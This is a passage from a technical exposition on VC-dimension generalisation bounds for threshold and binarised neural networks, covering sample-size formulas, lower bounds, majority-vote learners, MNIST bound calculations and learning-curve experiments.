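p ≤ 2 (log Π(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m

for every function with zero training error. For the running network at 95% confidence, the three inequalities give the following upper bounds on risk.

| Examples | No training errors, general bound | No training errors, special bound | 5% training error, general bound | 5% training error, relative bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
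| 100,000 | 0.23 | 0.019 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.080 | 0.0023 | 0.13 | 0.064 |

### How many examples a network needs

Baum and Haussler used the relative form to turn their growth bound into a sample size. For a target risk ε, they considered networks with training error at most ε/2. The gap divided by √p is then at least √ε/2 for any network with risk above ε. The probability that such a network exists is at most

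8 (2Nem/W)^W exp(−εm/16).

They showed that

m ≥ (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε)

examples are enough to make this less than 8 exp(−1.5W). The logarithm comes from the same source as the one in the bound on the VC dimension, since m has to outgrow a power of itself.

For the running network and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 19,520 × ln 1,920, or about 148,000 examples. The probability of failure is then below 10^−38, far smaller than necessary. Solving the inequality numerically at 95% confidence reduces the requirement to 108,000 examples.

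Baum and Haussler quote Widrow's rule of thumb, which is to use W/ε training examples, or ten per weight for an error of 10%. That gives 610 for the network in the running example. The theoretical formula gives a number 32 ln(32N/ε) times as large, which is 242 times here.

| Requirement for risk at most 0.1 | Examples |
|---|---|
| General inequality, training error at most 0.05 | 2,790,000 |
| Baum and Haussler's formula, training error at most 0.05 | 148,000 |
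| Their inequality solved numerically at 95% confidence | 108,000 |
| The same with Cover's count | 88,000 |
| No training errors, 95% confidence | 16,000 |
| The same with Cover's count | 13,000 |
| Widrow's rule | 610 |

At 95% confidence, switching from the general inequality to the relative one reduces the number of training examples required by a factof about 26, and requiring zero training error reduces it by another factor of about 7. Better counting of dichotomies reduces it by only about a fifth. The smallest theoretical number is still more than 20 times the number given by Widrow's rule. Baum and Haussler thought that Widrow's rule worked fairly well in practice and that the true constants were closer to 1 than to 32. They did not know whether the logarithm was necessary.

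### Removing a logarithm by chaining

The union bound in the proof treats the Π(2m) sets of errors as unrelated. Many differ in only a few examples, so if one function has a small gap, functions with similar errors probably do too. A technique called chaining uses this similarity.

We choose a finite set of functions, called a net, such that every function in the class is within distance 1 of some function in the net, where distance is the square root of the fraction of examples on which two functions differ. We then choose nets for distances 1/2, 1/4, and so on, and reach any function by a chain of steps from each net to the next finer one. For a class of VC dimension d, the logarithm of the number of functions needed at distance 2^(−k) is of order d(k + 1). A step at that level changes the predictions on only a small fraction of the examples, so the largest random fluctuation over all such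 steps is of order 2^(−k) √(d(k + 1)/m). Summing these fluctuations over k = 0, 1, 2, … gives a constant multiple of √(d/m), with no logarithm of m.

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (2026) uses this argument to show that minimising training error comes within ε of the best risk in the class after C(d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, for some constant C. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) works out the constants in a standard version of the argument, and its result implies that the largest gap is at most 60√(d/m) on average. Even if the VC dimension of the running network were only 51, its known lower bound, the bound would be 0.43 for a million examples, compared with 0.08 from simple counting. With a constant this large, chaining would give a smaller bound than simple counting only beyond 10^163 examples.

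For threshold networks, chaining removes only part of the logarithm from the guarantee. The growth bound contributes W ln(2Nem/W), which chaining replaces with a multiple of d. This removes the dependence on m/W, but a factor of log N can remain because d can be of order W log N.

### Choosing among architectures

Few people commit to one architecture before seeing any data. If they list K candidates in advance, they can apply the inequality to each with failure probability δ/K. By the union bound, all K guarantees then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and the user may choose among the trained networks in any way. This adds ln K to the ln(4/δ) term in the bound. For 100 architectures with the same growth bound as the network in the running example, the gap at 100,000 examples rises from 0.231 to 0.232.

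The list of architectures can be infinite. If the i-th architecture has a failure probability of δ/(i(i + 1)), the probabilities sum to δ, and the extra term for that architecture is ln(i(i + 1)). Each guarantee uses the growth function of its own architecture, so a larger network has a smaller guaranteed risk only if it reduces the training error by more than it increases the gap. Choosing the network with the smallest guaranteed risk is called structural risk minimisation.

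A user who has no list but makes decisions along the way need only count the possible outcomes. Twenty yes-or-no decisions based on the data lead to at most 2^20 architectures, which adds 13.9 to the logarithm. If none of these has a larger growth bound than the network in the running example, the gap at 100,000 examples is 0.234. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, apply the same reasoning to a whole training procedure. Their method adjusts a language model using only comparisons between versions of it. If each comparison has two possible results, b comparisons lead to at most 2^b final models, however many parameters the method adjusts. With 10,000 examples, up to 283 comparisons keep the gap within 0.1 at 95% confidence.

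Pruning selects from far more architectures, and the resulting increase in sample size is no longer negligible. Baum and Haussler's sample size becomes (32W/ε) ln(32NE′/ε) when training selects which of E′ original connections to keep. In the earlier example, pruning reduces a network of 1,000 units and a million connections to 500 units and 10,000 connections. The sample size for ε = 0.1 is then about 87 million, compared with 40 million if the remaining connections had been fixed in advance and about 4 billion for the full network.

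### How many examples are necessary

The guarantees so far could be loose because the proofs are wasteful or because learning really does require that many examples. Lower bounds help to separate the two. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, proved that every learning algorithm needs on the order of

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

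examples for some distribution, even in the realisable case.

The part of the lower bound that depends on d can be proved using a distribution that puts most of its probability on one uninformative point. The distribution covers d points that the class shatters. One has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1, the rare points, share the remaining 8ε equally. Fair coin tosses determine the labels of the rare points. Since the class shatters the set, some function in the class agrees with every label.

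If the learner sees m = (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, about 8εm = (d − 1)/4 of them fall on rare points. On average, at least three quarters of the rare points are therefore missing from the sample. The sample contains no information about the labels of these missing points, so any prediction for them is wrong half the time. The average error is at least 8ε × 3/4 × 1/2 = 3ε. Since the error on rare points cannot exceed 8ε, it must be above ε with probability at least 2/7. This probability is averaged over the coin tosses, so for at least one fixed labelling the learner's error is above ε with probability at least 2/7. The construction needs 8ε ≤ 1, which is why the theorem requires ε to be at most 1/8.

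The argument for the part that depends on δ uses only two functions, which differ on a set of probability ε. A sample of m examples misses this set with probability (1 − ε)^m, in which case the learner cannot tell the two functions apart.

Baum and Haussler combined this theorem with the slicing construction to show that a network with k hidden units needs at least (2⌊k/2⌋n − 1)/(32ε) examples. For the running network with ε = 0.1, this is 13 examples. Using the 51 points along the curve instead of the slicing construction raises it to 16. For a failure probability of 0.01, the term in ln(1/δ) gives 42 examples. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved the constants. They quote a bound on average risk which implies that, with 90 examples, every learner has an average risk above 0.1 on some distribution that the running network could label perfectly.

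So the network in the running example needs between 90 and 13,000 examples in the realisable case, if we ignore the difference between average risk and 95% confidence. Widrow's figure of 610 lies in this range. Some of the uncertainty comes from the VC dimension, which could be anywhere from 51 to 329, but most comes from the constants in the two theorems.

Learning is harder in the agnostic case because labels can be noisy. Suppose d shattered points are equally likely, and each has label 1 with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. The best function predicts the more likely label at every point. A learner needs about 1/ε² examples of a point to find out which label that is, and therefore about d/ε² examples in total. With substantially fewer, it predicts the wrong label at a fixed fraction of the points, and each mistake adds 2ε to the error at that point. The sample size that chaining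 gives for minimising training error has the same order, so this method is optimal up to a constant.

These results also settle much of what Baum and Haussler left open about the logarithm in their sample size, which is of order (W/ε) log(N/ε). Some threshold networks have VC dimension of order W log N, so any learner for them needs on the order of (W/ε) log N examples for the worst distribution, and the log N factor is necessary. The log(1/ε) factor can be removed, but only by using a different kind of learner.

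### Learners that vote

In the realisable case, any network without training errors reaches risk ε after on the order of (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. The lower bound on the number of examples lacks the factor ln(1/ε), but for some classes, every algorithm that always returns a function from the class needs this factor.

An example is the class of functions on M points that output 1 at exactly d of them, where M is much larger than d. Its VC dimension is d. Let the correct function output 1 on d points chosen at random, and let the distribution be uniform over the others, so that every training example has the label 0. The learner must return a function from the class, so it has to choose d points at which to output 1, and its best option is to choose them from the points absent from the sample. If the sample misses at least d of the points that can occur, at least half of these choices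 are wrong on average. Seeing all but d of the points that can occur takes about M ln(M/d) examples, because most draws towards the end repeat points already seen. The risk ε is about d/M, so the number of examples is of order (d/ε) ln(1/ε). A learner free to return a function outside the class could output 0 everywhere and make no errors.

In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, Hanneke (2016) built on work by Simon to give the first learner that matches the lower bound for every class. The learner recursively divides the data into many overlapping subsamples, finds a separate function that makes no errors on each one, and takes a majority vote. Larsen proved in 2023 that bagging, a much older method that draws the subsamples at random, is also optimal. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) report in *Majority-of-Three* that the number of subsamples need only be of order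 ln(m/δ).

Aden-Ali and colleagues studied an even simpler rule, which splits the examples into three equal parts, trains a function on each part, and takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the functions are wrong, and a rough calculation shows why that is rare. Suppose the first function errs on a region of probability (d/m) ln(m/d), about as large as the theory allows. The second function's training examples include about d ln(m/d) from that region, and it labels all of them correctly. Applying the usual bound within the region then shows that both functions are wrong with probability of only about (d/m) ln ln(m/d), compared with (d/m) ln(m/d) for the first function alone.

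Aden-Ali and colleagues proved a high-probability bound close to that and conjectured that the remaining factor was unnecessary. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (June 2026). With probability at least 1 − δ, the vote of three has risk at most 10^7 (d + ln(1/δ))/m.

For the running network, the vote is itself a larger threshold network, made of three copies and one more unit, with 19 units and 187 weights in total. The theorem does not help to decide how many examples to collect, because its constant is too large. Even with d = 51, it requires 5.4 billion examples to guarantee a risk of 0.1, whereas the simple counting bound requires 16,000 for any single network with no training errors. The theorem is important for its order of growth. Unlike the deviation inequality, it assumes that training can find a network with no errors on each part of the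 data.

### Between the realisable and agnostic cases

Most problems fall between the two extremes. The best network in the class makes some errors, but not many. Let p* be its risk. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi's lower bounds imply that, for some class of VC dimension d and some distribution, every learner exceeds p* with probability at least δ by a constant times

√( p*(d + ln(1/δ)) / m ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / m.

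When p* is zero, only the second term remains, giving the realisable rate. When p* is a fixed positive number, the first term dominates and gives the agnostic rate. The guarantee for minimising training error is nearly as good, but the part of each term that contains d has an extra factor, √ln(1/p*) in the first term and ln(m/d) in the second.

Whether any learner could match the lower bound for all values of p* remained open until August 2026, when Mathiasen and colleagues constructed one. Their starting point is the problem of predicting one hidden label when all the other labels are known. Think of the 2^m labellings of m inputs as the corners of a cube. Hiding one label leaves two possible corners, joined by an edge, and a prediction rule chooses one end of every edge. For a given true labelling, the rule makes as many errors as there are edges at that corner on which it chose the other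 end. Mathiasen and colleagues show that some rule makes at most

s + 120√(ds) + 7,202d

errors at every corner, where s is the smallest number of errors that any function in the class makes on that labelling. The coefficient of s is exactly 1. An earlier rule by Long had a larger coefficient, which would leave the learner with a multiple of p* however much data it had.

The method for obtaining a classifier for new inputs applies the rule to longer and longer initial parts of the sample, averages the predictions, and then uses fresh examples to choose the threshold above which the average counts as a 1. The resulting classifier is generally not in the class. Its guarantee has the same form as the lower bound, but with a constant of 2 × 10^8 and with ln(48/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). For the network in the running example, with p* = 0.05, it would take more than 10^19 examples to guarantee a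 risk within 0.1 of the best, whereas the general inequality needs 2.8 million to guarantee this for plain minimisation of training error.

| Case | Necessary examples | Minimising training error | Best known learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realisable | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε | (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε |
| Agnostic | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² |

The entries are orders of growth for the worst class of a given VC dimension. In the agnostic case, ε is the excess over p*.

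*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the input always determines the label, whether the faster rate is possible in the agnostic setting depends on the diameter of the class. The diameter is the largest number of points on which two functions in the class differ. For a class with finite diameter K, on the order of K^(1/3)/ε examples suffice if we treat d and δ as fixed and ignore logarithms, and some classes need that many. The learner combines minimising training error with memorising the labels of the training inputs. The hard cases again involve rare points, this time with fixed labels that lean slightly towards 0 or 1, and memorising the sampled points does not show which way the rest lean.

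With ten binary inputs, the running network has diameter 1,024, because it can output 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere. With real inputs its diameter is infinite, and an earlier theorem by Ben-David and Urner shows that learning then needs at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² examples. Noise-free labels are therefore not enough to give threshold networks with real inputs the faster rate in the worst case.

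## Computing the guarantee for trained networks

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. Separating the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 is a two-class task. A single threshold unit with a weight for every pixel has VC dimension 785, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma ln Π(2m) is at most 785 ln(2em/785), or about 4,733. At 95% confidence, the deviation inequality then bounds the gap between training error and risk by √(8 × 4,738/60,000), or 0.79. Cover's exact count lowers 4,733 to 4,722, which still gives 0.79. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 6.8 million training images.

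With two hidden units, ln Π(2m) is at most 2 × 4,722 plus ln 14, since the output unit can compute 14 functions. The bound on the gap rises to 1.12, so the guarantee is vacuous. The relative-deviation form and the bound for networks without training errors remain non-vacuous for slightly larger networks.

| Network | Gap, general inequality | Risk at 5% training error, relative form | Risk at no training errors, relative form | Risk at no training errors, special bound |
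|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold unit | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 2 hidden units | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 3 hidden units | 1.37 | above 1 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 4 hidden units | 1.59 | above 1 | above 1 | 0.91 |
| 5 hidden units | 1.77 | above 1 | above 1 | above 1 |

For one unit with 5% training error, the relative form lowers the bound on risk from 0.84 to 0.41. A coin toss has risk 0.5 in a two-class task, so a bound above 0.5 is of no use even if it is below 1. The largest network with a useful bound has two hidden units, and its bound is useful only if it makes no training errors.

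### Binarised networks

Most trained networks do not have threshold units, because gradient descent cannot adjust weights through a step function, whose derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump. Binarised networks are an exception. Their weights and hidden-unit outputs are all 1 or −1, which saves memory and energy.

*Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) trains threshold networks with binary weights by keeping a real-valued copy of every weight. Only the signs of these copies are used to compute the network's output. The gradients are computed with the straight-through estimator, which treats the derivative of the step function as 1 for inputs between −1 and 1 and 0 elsewhere. These gradients are used to update the real-valued copies, which are then clipped to the range from −1 to 1. After training, the network needs only the signs of the copies. Batch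 normalisation shifts and rescales each hidden unit's weighted sum before the sign is taken, which gives the unit an adjustable threshold.

Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues (2016), in *Quantized Neural Networks*, report results for two such networks on the ten-digit task, both with three hidden layers. The larger has 4,096 units per layer and a test error of 0.96%. It was trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The smaller has 2,048 units per layer and a test error of 1.40%, and was trained without dropout. They set aside the last 10,000 training images to decide when to stop training and did not retrain on them, so m = 50,000.

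The output layer consists of ten weighted sums, and the largest determines the digit. Since the VC dimension applies only to two labels, the calculations below replace these ten outputs with a single threshold unit. This removes only about 0.1% to 0.2% of the weights. The larger network then has

W = 785 × 4,096 + 2 × 4,097 × 4,096 + 4,097 = 36,782,081

weights and N = 12,289 computation units.

One-bit weights also make it possible to count the functions directly. The thresholds are real numbers, but only finitely many of them give different functions. A pixel has 256 possible values, so the weighted sum of a first-layer unit has at most 199,921 values. The threshold therefore adds only 17.6 bits to the 784 bits for the weights. In the later layers of the larger network, a threshold adds 12 bits to the 4,096 bits for the weights.

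| | 2,048 units per layer | 4,096 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test error, ten digits | 1.40% | 0.96% |
| Weights W | 10.0 million | 36.8 million |
| VC dimension with real weights, at most | 188 million | 733 million |
| VC dimension with one-bit weights, at most | 10.1 million | 36.9 million |
| Examples for a gap of 0.1, real weights | 161 billion | 613 billion |
| Examples for a gap of 0.1, one-bit weights | 349 million | 1.28 billion |

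The finite count reduces the required number of examples by a factor of more than 400, but the requirement is still about 7,000 times the 50,000 available for the smaller network and 26,000 times for the larger one. With those 50,000 examples, the finite-class formula bounds the gap by 8.4 for the smaller network and 16 for the larger. Both bounds are worse than any from the deviation inequality, which never exceed about 3.3 because Π(2m) is at most 2^(2m). The actual gap cannot be much more than one percentage point, given how low the test errors are.

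With real weights, a better upper bound on the VC dimension would not help, because the VC dimension itself is too large. In the smaller network, a single second-layer unit can serve as the output unit of a network with one hidden layer, and the later layers can pass on its label. The VC dimension is therefore at least 784 × 2,048 + 1, or about 1.6 million, which is 32 times the number of training examples. This lower bound does not carry over to one-bit weights, because its construction requires placing each hidden unit's hyperplane precisely.

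The same training method works for convolutional networks, but the bound is no better. Hubara and colleagues obtained test errors of 10.15% and 11.40% in two versions of an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their network has about 14.0 million one-bit weights, calculated from the layer sizes they list, even though its convolutional layers share weights. That is 312 bits for each of the 45,000 training images not held out for validation, and the finite-class bound on the generalisation gap is above 10.

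On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, a binarised version of the AlexNet architecture classified 41.8% of test images correctly, compared with 56.6% for the original. Training could not bring the training error to zero, and it stayed fairly close to the validation error, so the gap between the two was small. However, a single layer of this network, connecting 4,096 units to 4,096 others, has 14 one-bit weights per training image. That layer alone brings the finite-class bound on the gap to 2.2.

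### Smaller networks on the two-class task

In *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Aggregated Binary Activated Neural Networks with Probabilities over Representations*, Fortier-Dubois, Leblanc and colleagues (2021) trained binarised networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. These networks have a single output, so the bounds apply directly. The table compares the measured errors with bounds on risk at 95% confidence. The bounds are computed for 60,000 training examples, which makes them lower than they should be, because a fifth of the training data was held back for validation.

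| Hidden units | Training error | Test error | Bound, one-bit weights | Bound, real weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.3% | 13.3% | 22% | 86% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 70% | above 100% |

The finite count gives a useful guarantee for the network with two hidden units, less than twice the measured error. The count allows 802 bits for each hidden unit, including its threshold, and at most 14 functions for the output unit. The gap is then at most 0.097, compared with 1.12 from the deviation inequality with real weights. The squared gap is about 135 times smaller. A factor of 8.5 comes from the count, which allows at most 2^802 functions per hidden unit, while a real-weighted unit can label 120,000 images in about 2^6,812 ways. The remaining factor of 16 comes from using Hoeffding's inequality directly, without a second sample.

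The finite-class bound stays below 1 for up to 215 hidden units, but the gap alone exceeds 0.5 from 54 units on. A sharper inequality helps only a little. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) states a form of the Chernoff bound that is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality when error rates are small. Combined with a union bound over all functions, it lowers the 22% in the table to 20% and the 70% to 65%.

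Increasing the number of hidden units from 2 to 100 reduces the test error by 9.7 percentage points but raises the bound from 22% to 70%. Structural risk minimisation using these bounds would therefore select the 2-unit network, which has almost four times the test error of the 100-unit network.

Threshold networks can also have real-valued weights. In *Dichotomize and Generalize*, Letarte, Germain and colleagues (2019) train them by adding Gaussian noise to the weights and averaging the outputs. Each network's output jumps, but the average varies smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can adjust them. Fortier-Dubois and colleagues used this method only to minimise training error, with one layer of 100 hidden units, and the averaged predictor had a training error of 0.6% and a test error of 2.2%. They found that the single network without the noise usually did about as well or slightly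 worse. That architecture has 78,601 weights, and its VC dimension is between 78,401 and about 953,000. Even the lower figure is more than the number of training images, so the architecture can fit any labels on some set of 60,000 points with 784 coordinates.

ReLU networks show the same pattern on this task. Dziugaite and Roy trained six of them on 55,000 images, with one to three hidden layers of 300 to 1,200 units. The best known upper bounds on the VC dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million, while the test errors were between 1.3% and 1.8%. The architecture with the bound of 187 million had a test error of 1.5%, while one of the two with a bound of 26 million had a test error of 1.8%. That smaller architecture has a single hidden layer of 600 units, and with threshold units its upper bound would be about 7.1 million.

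They also note that 72 units in the first hidden layer are enough to make bounds of this type vacuous for these images. The lower bound for threshold networks gives almost the same figure, since kn + 1 exceeds 55,000 once there are 71 hidden units.

### Learning curves on artificial tasks

Image experiments compare a bound with the error at one sample size. Cohn and Tesauro's *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* instead measured how average error falls as the number of examples grows, using tasks for which they could generate as much data as they wanted. There were two tasks, each in a binary and a real-valued version.

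- Majority: the inputs are 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if more than half of them are 1.
- Real-valued threshold: the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if their sum is more than half the number of inputs.
- Majority-XOR: the label is 1 if the last input disagrees with the majority of the others.
- Threshold-XOR: the label is 1 if the last input, which is binary, disagrees with the real-valued threshold function of the others.

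A single threshold unit can compute the first two functions, but the other two need hidden units. In theory two hidden units are enough, but Cohn and Tesauro found that training converged reliably only with three. They therefore used networks with 50 inputs and no hidden units for the first two functions, and networks with 26 inputs, 3 hidden units and 1 output for the other two.

Cohn and Tesauro used sigmoids for all units and trained the networks by backpropagation. The bound for networks without hidden units still applies, because thresholding a sigmoid's output at a fixed level gives a threshold unit. The bounds for threshold networks do not cover the networks with sigmoid hidden units, for which the best known upper bounds are much larger.

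In each run, they drew m examples uniformly at random, trained the network until it classified all of them correctly by a set margin, and tested it on 2,048 new examples. They discarded runs that had not converged after 50,000 passes through the data. For the first pair of tasks, m went from 40 to 500 in steps of 20, with 20 runs at each size, for a total of 480 runs per task. About 3.8% of the majority runs and 7.7% of the real-valued runs failed to converge. For the second pair, m went up to 1,000, with 40 runs at each size, for a total of 1,960 runs per task. Of these, 1,702 converged for majority-XOR and 1,840 for threshold-XOR.

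They then fitted two curves to the average error e:

e = A exp(−m/m₀) and e = B/(m + a).

The second curve has the 1/m form that theory gives for networks without training errors. They judged each fit by plotting log e or 1/e against m, whichever makes the curve a straight line, and calculating the squared correlation coefficient r². They also generated artificial data by adding noise to the best-fitting curve, to see what values of r² to expect if the curve were correct.

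On majority, the exponential curve fitted well. Its r² of 0.982 was higher than on 40% of its artificial data sets, while the r² of the 1/m curve was higher than on only 6% of its artificial data sets. With real-valued inputs, the 1/m curve fitted better. Its r² of 0.996 was higher than on 40% of its artificial data sets, while the exponential curve's r² of 0.943 was higher than on only 14%.

For the second pair, the error curves changed shape at about 200 examples, so the fits cover only the part from there on. Threshold-XOR again followed the 1/m curve, with r² = 0.997 compared with 0.959 for the exponential. Majority-XOR seemed to be exponential, with r² = 0.994 compared with 0.940 for the 1/m curve, but the test with artificial data was inconclusive. The exponential fit was better than the fits to 40% of its artificial data sets, and the 1/m fit was better than the fits to 60% of its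 own. Part of the majority-XOR curve also seemed to fall more slowly than an exponential.

Cohn and Tesauro compared the curves with two theoretical bounds, using the number of weights as an estimate of the VC dimension for the networks with hidden units. All four curves lay below both bounds. The errors on the real-valued tasks were within a small constant factor of a bound by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, while the errors on the binary tasks fell much faster. Cohn and Tesauro point out that this bound may not strictly apply, because it assumes an optimal Bayesian learner and backpropagation may not be one. The other bound, by Blumer and colleagues, was too large to fit on their graph for the networks with hidden units.

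The computable guarantee is also far above the measured errors. For a threshold unit with 50 inputs and 500 examples, the bound for networks without training errors, calculated using Cover's count, gives an error bound of 1.15 at 95% confidence. The experiments support the 1/m rate for real-valued inputs, but with a much smaller constant than in the simple counting bound. They cover noise-free labels, uniformly distributed inputs and target functions that the networks could represent exactly.

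Several checks made it less likely that the training procedure produced the shapes of the curves. Learning rate, momentum and the size of the initial weights had no significant effect over wide ranges. Changing how often the weights were updated altered the constants but not the type of curve. Across hundreds of runs, training for longer did not significantly raise test error.

Statistical theories of learning from around 1990 offered an explanation for the exponential curves. If every imperfect network has an error above some fixed level, the chance that an imperfect network fits all m examples falls exponentially with m. With real-valued inputs there is no such gap between perfect and imperfect networks, because a small shift of the dividing hyperplane can make the error as small as one likes. Binary inputs do not guarantee a gap either. A threshold unit with 25 of its 50 weights slightly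 larger than the rest can differ from the majority function on a single input out of 2^50. A gap could therefore arise only if training rarely ended at such near-perfect networks. Cohn and Tesauro's longer paper, *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (1992), reports no evidence of the gap in the cases with exponential curves.

### Measuring an effective VC dimension

If the VC dimension is too pessimistic for a particular kind of data, one might try to measure a smaller, effective value. Vapnik, Levin and LeCun (1994) proposed a method in *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine*. They measured the largest difference between a classifier's error rates on two separate data sets, for data sets of various sizes, and fit a theoretical curve to the results with the effective VC dimension as the unknown.

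Ordinary training can find the function in a class whose error rates differ most between two data sets of equal size. Reversing all the labels in the second set gives a function with original error rates e₁ and e₂ an average error of (e₁ + 1 − e₂)/2, so minimising this error maximises e₂ − e₁. If the class shatters the combined inputs, the maximum difference is 1. Once the sets are too large to shatter, it falls as they grow, and this decline begins at larger sizes for a class with a larger VC dimension.

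They tested the method on several types of linear classifier. An ordinary threshold unit with n inputs has VC-dimension n + 1, so the estimate is easy to check. Networks with hidden units are harder to measure, because training may miss the function with the largest difference, which makes the estimate too low. The measurements are also noisy. Shao, Cherkassky and Li (2000), in *Measuring the VC-Dimension Using Optimized Experimental Design*, obtained more accurate estimates by varying the number of repetitions with the sample size. These estimates also led to better choices of model complexity and more accurate predictions.

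An estimate of the VC dimension is not a proven upper bound, so using it in the deviation inequality gives no guarantee unless the calculation also allows for the estimate's error. The value would also have to be very small for the guarantee to be useful. With 60,000 examples, the general inequality guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only if the VC dimension is at most 6. The bound for networks without training errors guarantees a risk of at most 0.1 if the VC dimension is at most 296. A single threshold unit that takes MNIST images as input already has a VC dimension of 785.

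Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik (1994), in *On the Effective VC Dimension*, obtained a much tighter interval by changing what they were trying to bound. Their measure of capacity depends on the data and the training algorithm, and they bound the difference between the errors on a training set and a test set, instead of the difference between training error and risk. Part of the gain is easy to calculate for a fixed architecture. With two samples of equal size, the first step of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis proof is no longer necessary, and the bound becomes

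√( 2 (ln Π(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ),

which is about half the earlier one. For a single threshold unit and two sets of 60,000 digit images, it is 0.40 instead of 0.79, and it stays below 1 for networks with up to six hidden units.

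## Finding why the guarantee is loose

A guarantee can be loose because its proof is wasteful or because it covers cases far worse than the one at hand. For large networks, a better proof would not help much. The smaller binarised digit network had a test error of 1.40%, but with real weights its architecture shatters some set of about 1.6 million points. If these points are equally likely and fair coin tosses determine their labels, some choice of weights still labels every point correctly. But 50,000 training examples cover only about 3% of the points, so the risk of a learner trained on them is almost certain to exceed 0.48. Any guarantee that depends only on the architecture must cover this case, so it cannot promise a risk below 0.48.

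Real digits are easier than this case in three ways that the guarantee does not take into account. Their distribution is not the worst possible, their labels follow a pattern, and training does not pick the worst function that fits the data.

### Slack in the proof

For small networks, the proof itself can make the guarantee much looser than necessary, and in the simplest case we can calculate by how much. Take a threshold unit with two inputs and a threshold of 0, so that its dividing line passes through the origin. Starting from the correct line, we can turn the line either way until it meets a training example, and every position in between fits the data. Kowalczyk, Szymanski and colleagues calculate in *Examples of learning curves from a modified VC-formalism* that, with m training examples, the worst of these lines has an average risk of 1.5/(m + 1) when inputs are equally likely to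 lie in every direction. The result is the same for any distribution that gives no single direction positive probability, because a line's risk is the probability that an input falls in the region the line swept through as it turned.

With 100 examples the average is 0.015, and the worst line has risk below 0.036 in 95% of samples. The bound for functions without training errors gives 0.28 at the same confidence, so the proof gives a bound nearly eight times larger than necessary here.

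Kowalczyk and colleagues also study a threshold unit on points along the curve (t, t², …, t²⁰), where t is uniform between 0 and 1 and the correct label is always 1. The unit's output can change 20 times along the curve, so a unit that fits every example can still output 0 throughout ten of the gaps between examples. With 420 examples, the worst such unit has an average risk between 0.11 and 0.12, almost five times the total length of ten average gaps, because its errors can fall in the ten widest gaps. The factor ln(m/d) in the bound reflects this selection of the widest gaps, so no better proof could remove it for the worst unit. The bound is 0.66, about six times the worst unit's average risk.

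### Typical functions and particular distributions

A learner may return a better function than the worst one that fits the data. In *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues analyse a typical function that fits. They draw the correct function from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the class. The learner sees m labelled examples, then picks at random from the functions that fit them all, with probability proportional to the prior.

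Suppose that a fraction p of the functions that still fit, weighted by the prior, give the next input the label 1. From the learner's point of view the correct function is another random draw from the same set, so the two disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The next label carries

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

bits of information, and 2p(1 − p) is never more than H(p)/2. The expected number of mistakes over m predictions is therefore at most half the total information in the m labels. That information cannot exceed log Π(m) bits, so the expected number of mistakes is at most (log Π(m))/2.

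For the running network, Cover's count gives log Π(10,000) ≤ 577, so a learner of this kind makes at most 289 mistakes on average in its first 10,000 predictions. More examples cannot raise its average risk, so that risk is at most 0.029 after 10,000 examples. The same count gives a bound of 0.13, at 95% confidence, for the worst network without training errors. The 0.029 bound holds for every input distribution and every prior, but it is an average over correct functions drawn from that prior.

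For a single threshold unit, Haussler and colleagues also calculate the average risk when the inputs and the correct weights are both uniform on a sphere. It is about 0.62d/m for a randomly chosen function that fits the data and about 0.44d/m for a weighted vote of all such functions, which is the best possible prediction. Both results assume that d is large and m is much larger than d, and they rely on standard assumptions from statistical physics. The general upper bounds for any class and any distribution are 2d/m and d/m, respectively.

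| A threshold unit with d = 785 and 60,000 examples | Risk |
|---|---|
| Worst function that fits, any distribution, 95% confidence | 0.23 |
| Random function that fits, any distribution, on average | 0.026 |
| Random function that fits, uniform on a sphere, on average | 0.008 |

Replacing the worst function with a typical one lowers the figure by a factor of about nine, though part of that reduction comes from replacing 95% confidence with an average. Specifying the distribution lowers it by another factor of three.

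All these rates are proportional to 1/m, but learning curves can also fall exponentially or drop suddenly to zero. The statistical-physics account explains this by counting functions separately at each level of risk. A function with risk r fits m random examples with probability (1 − r)^m. Functions with high risk are ruled out quickly as m grows, so the curve depends on how many functions have low risk. The VC argument uses one count, Π(2m), for every level of risk.

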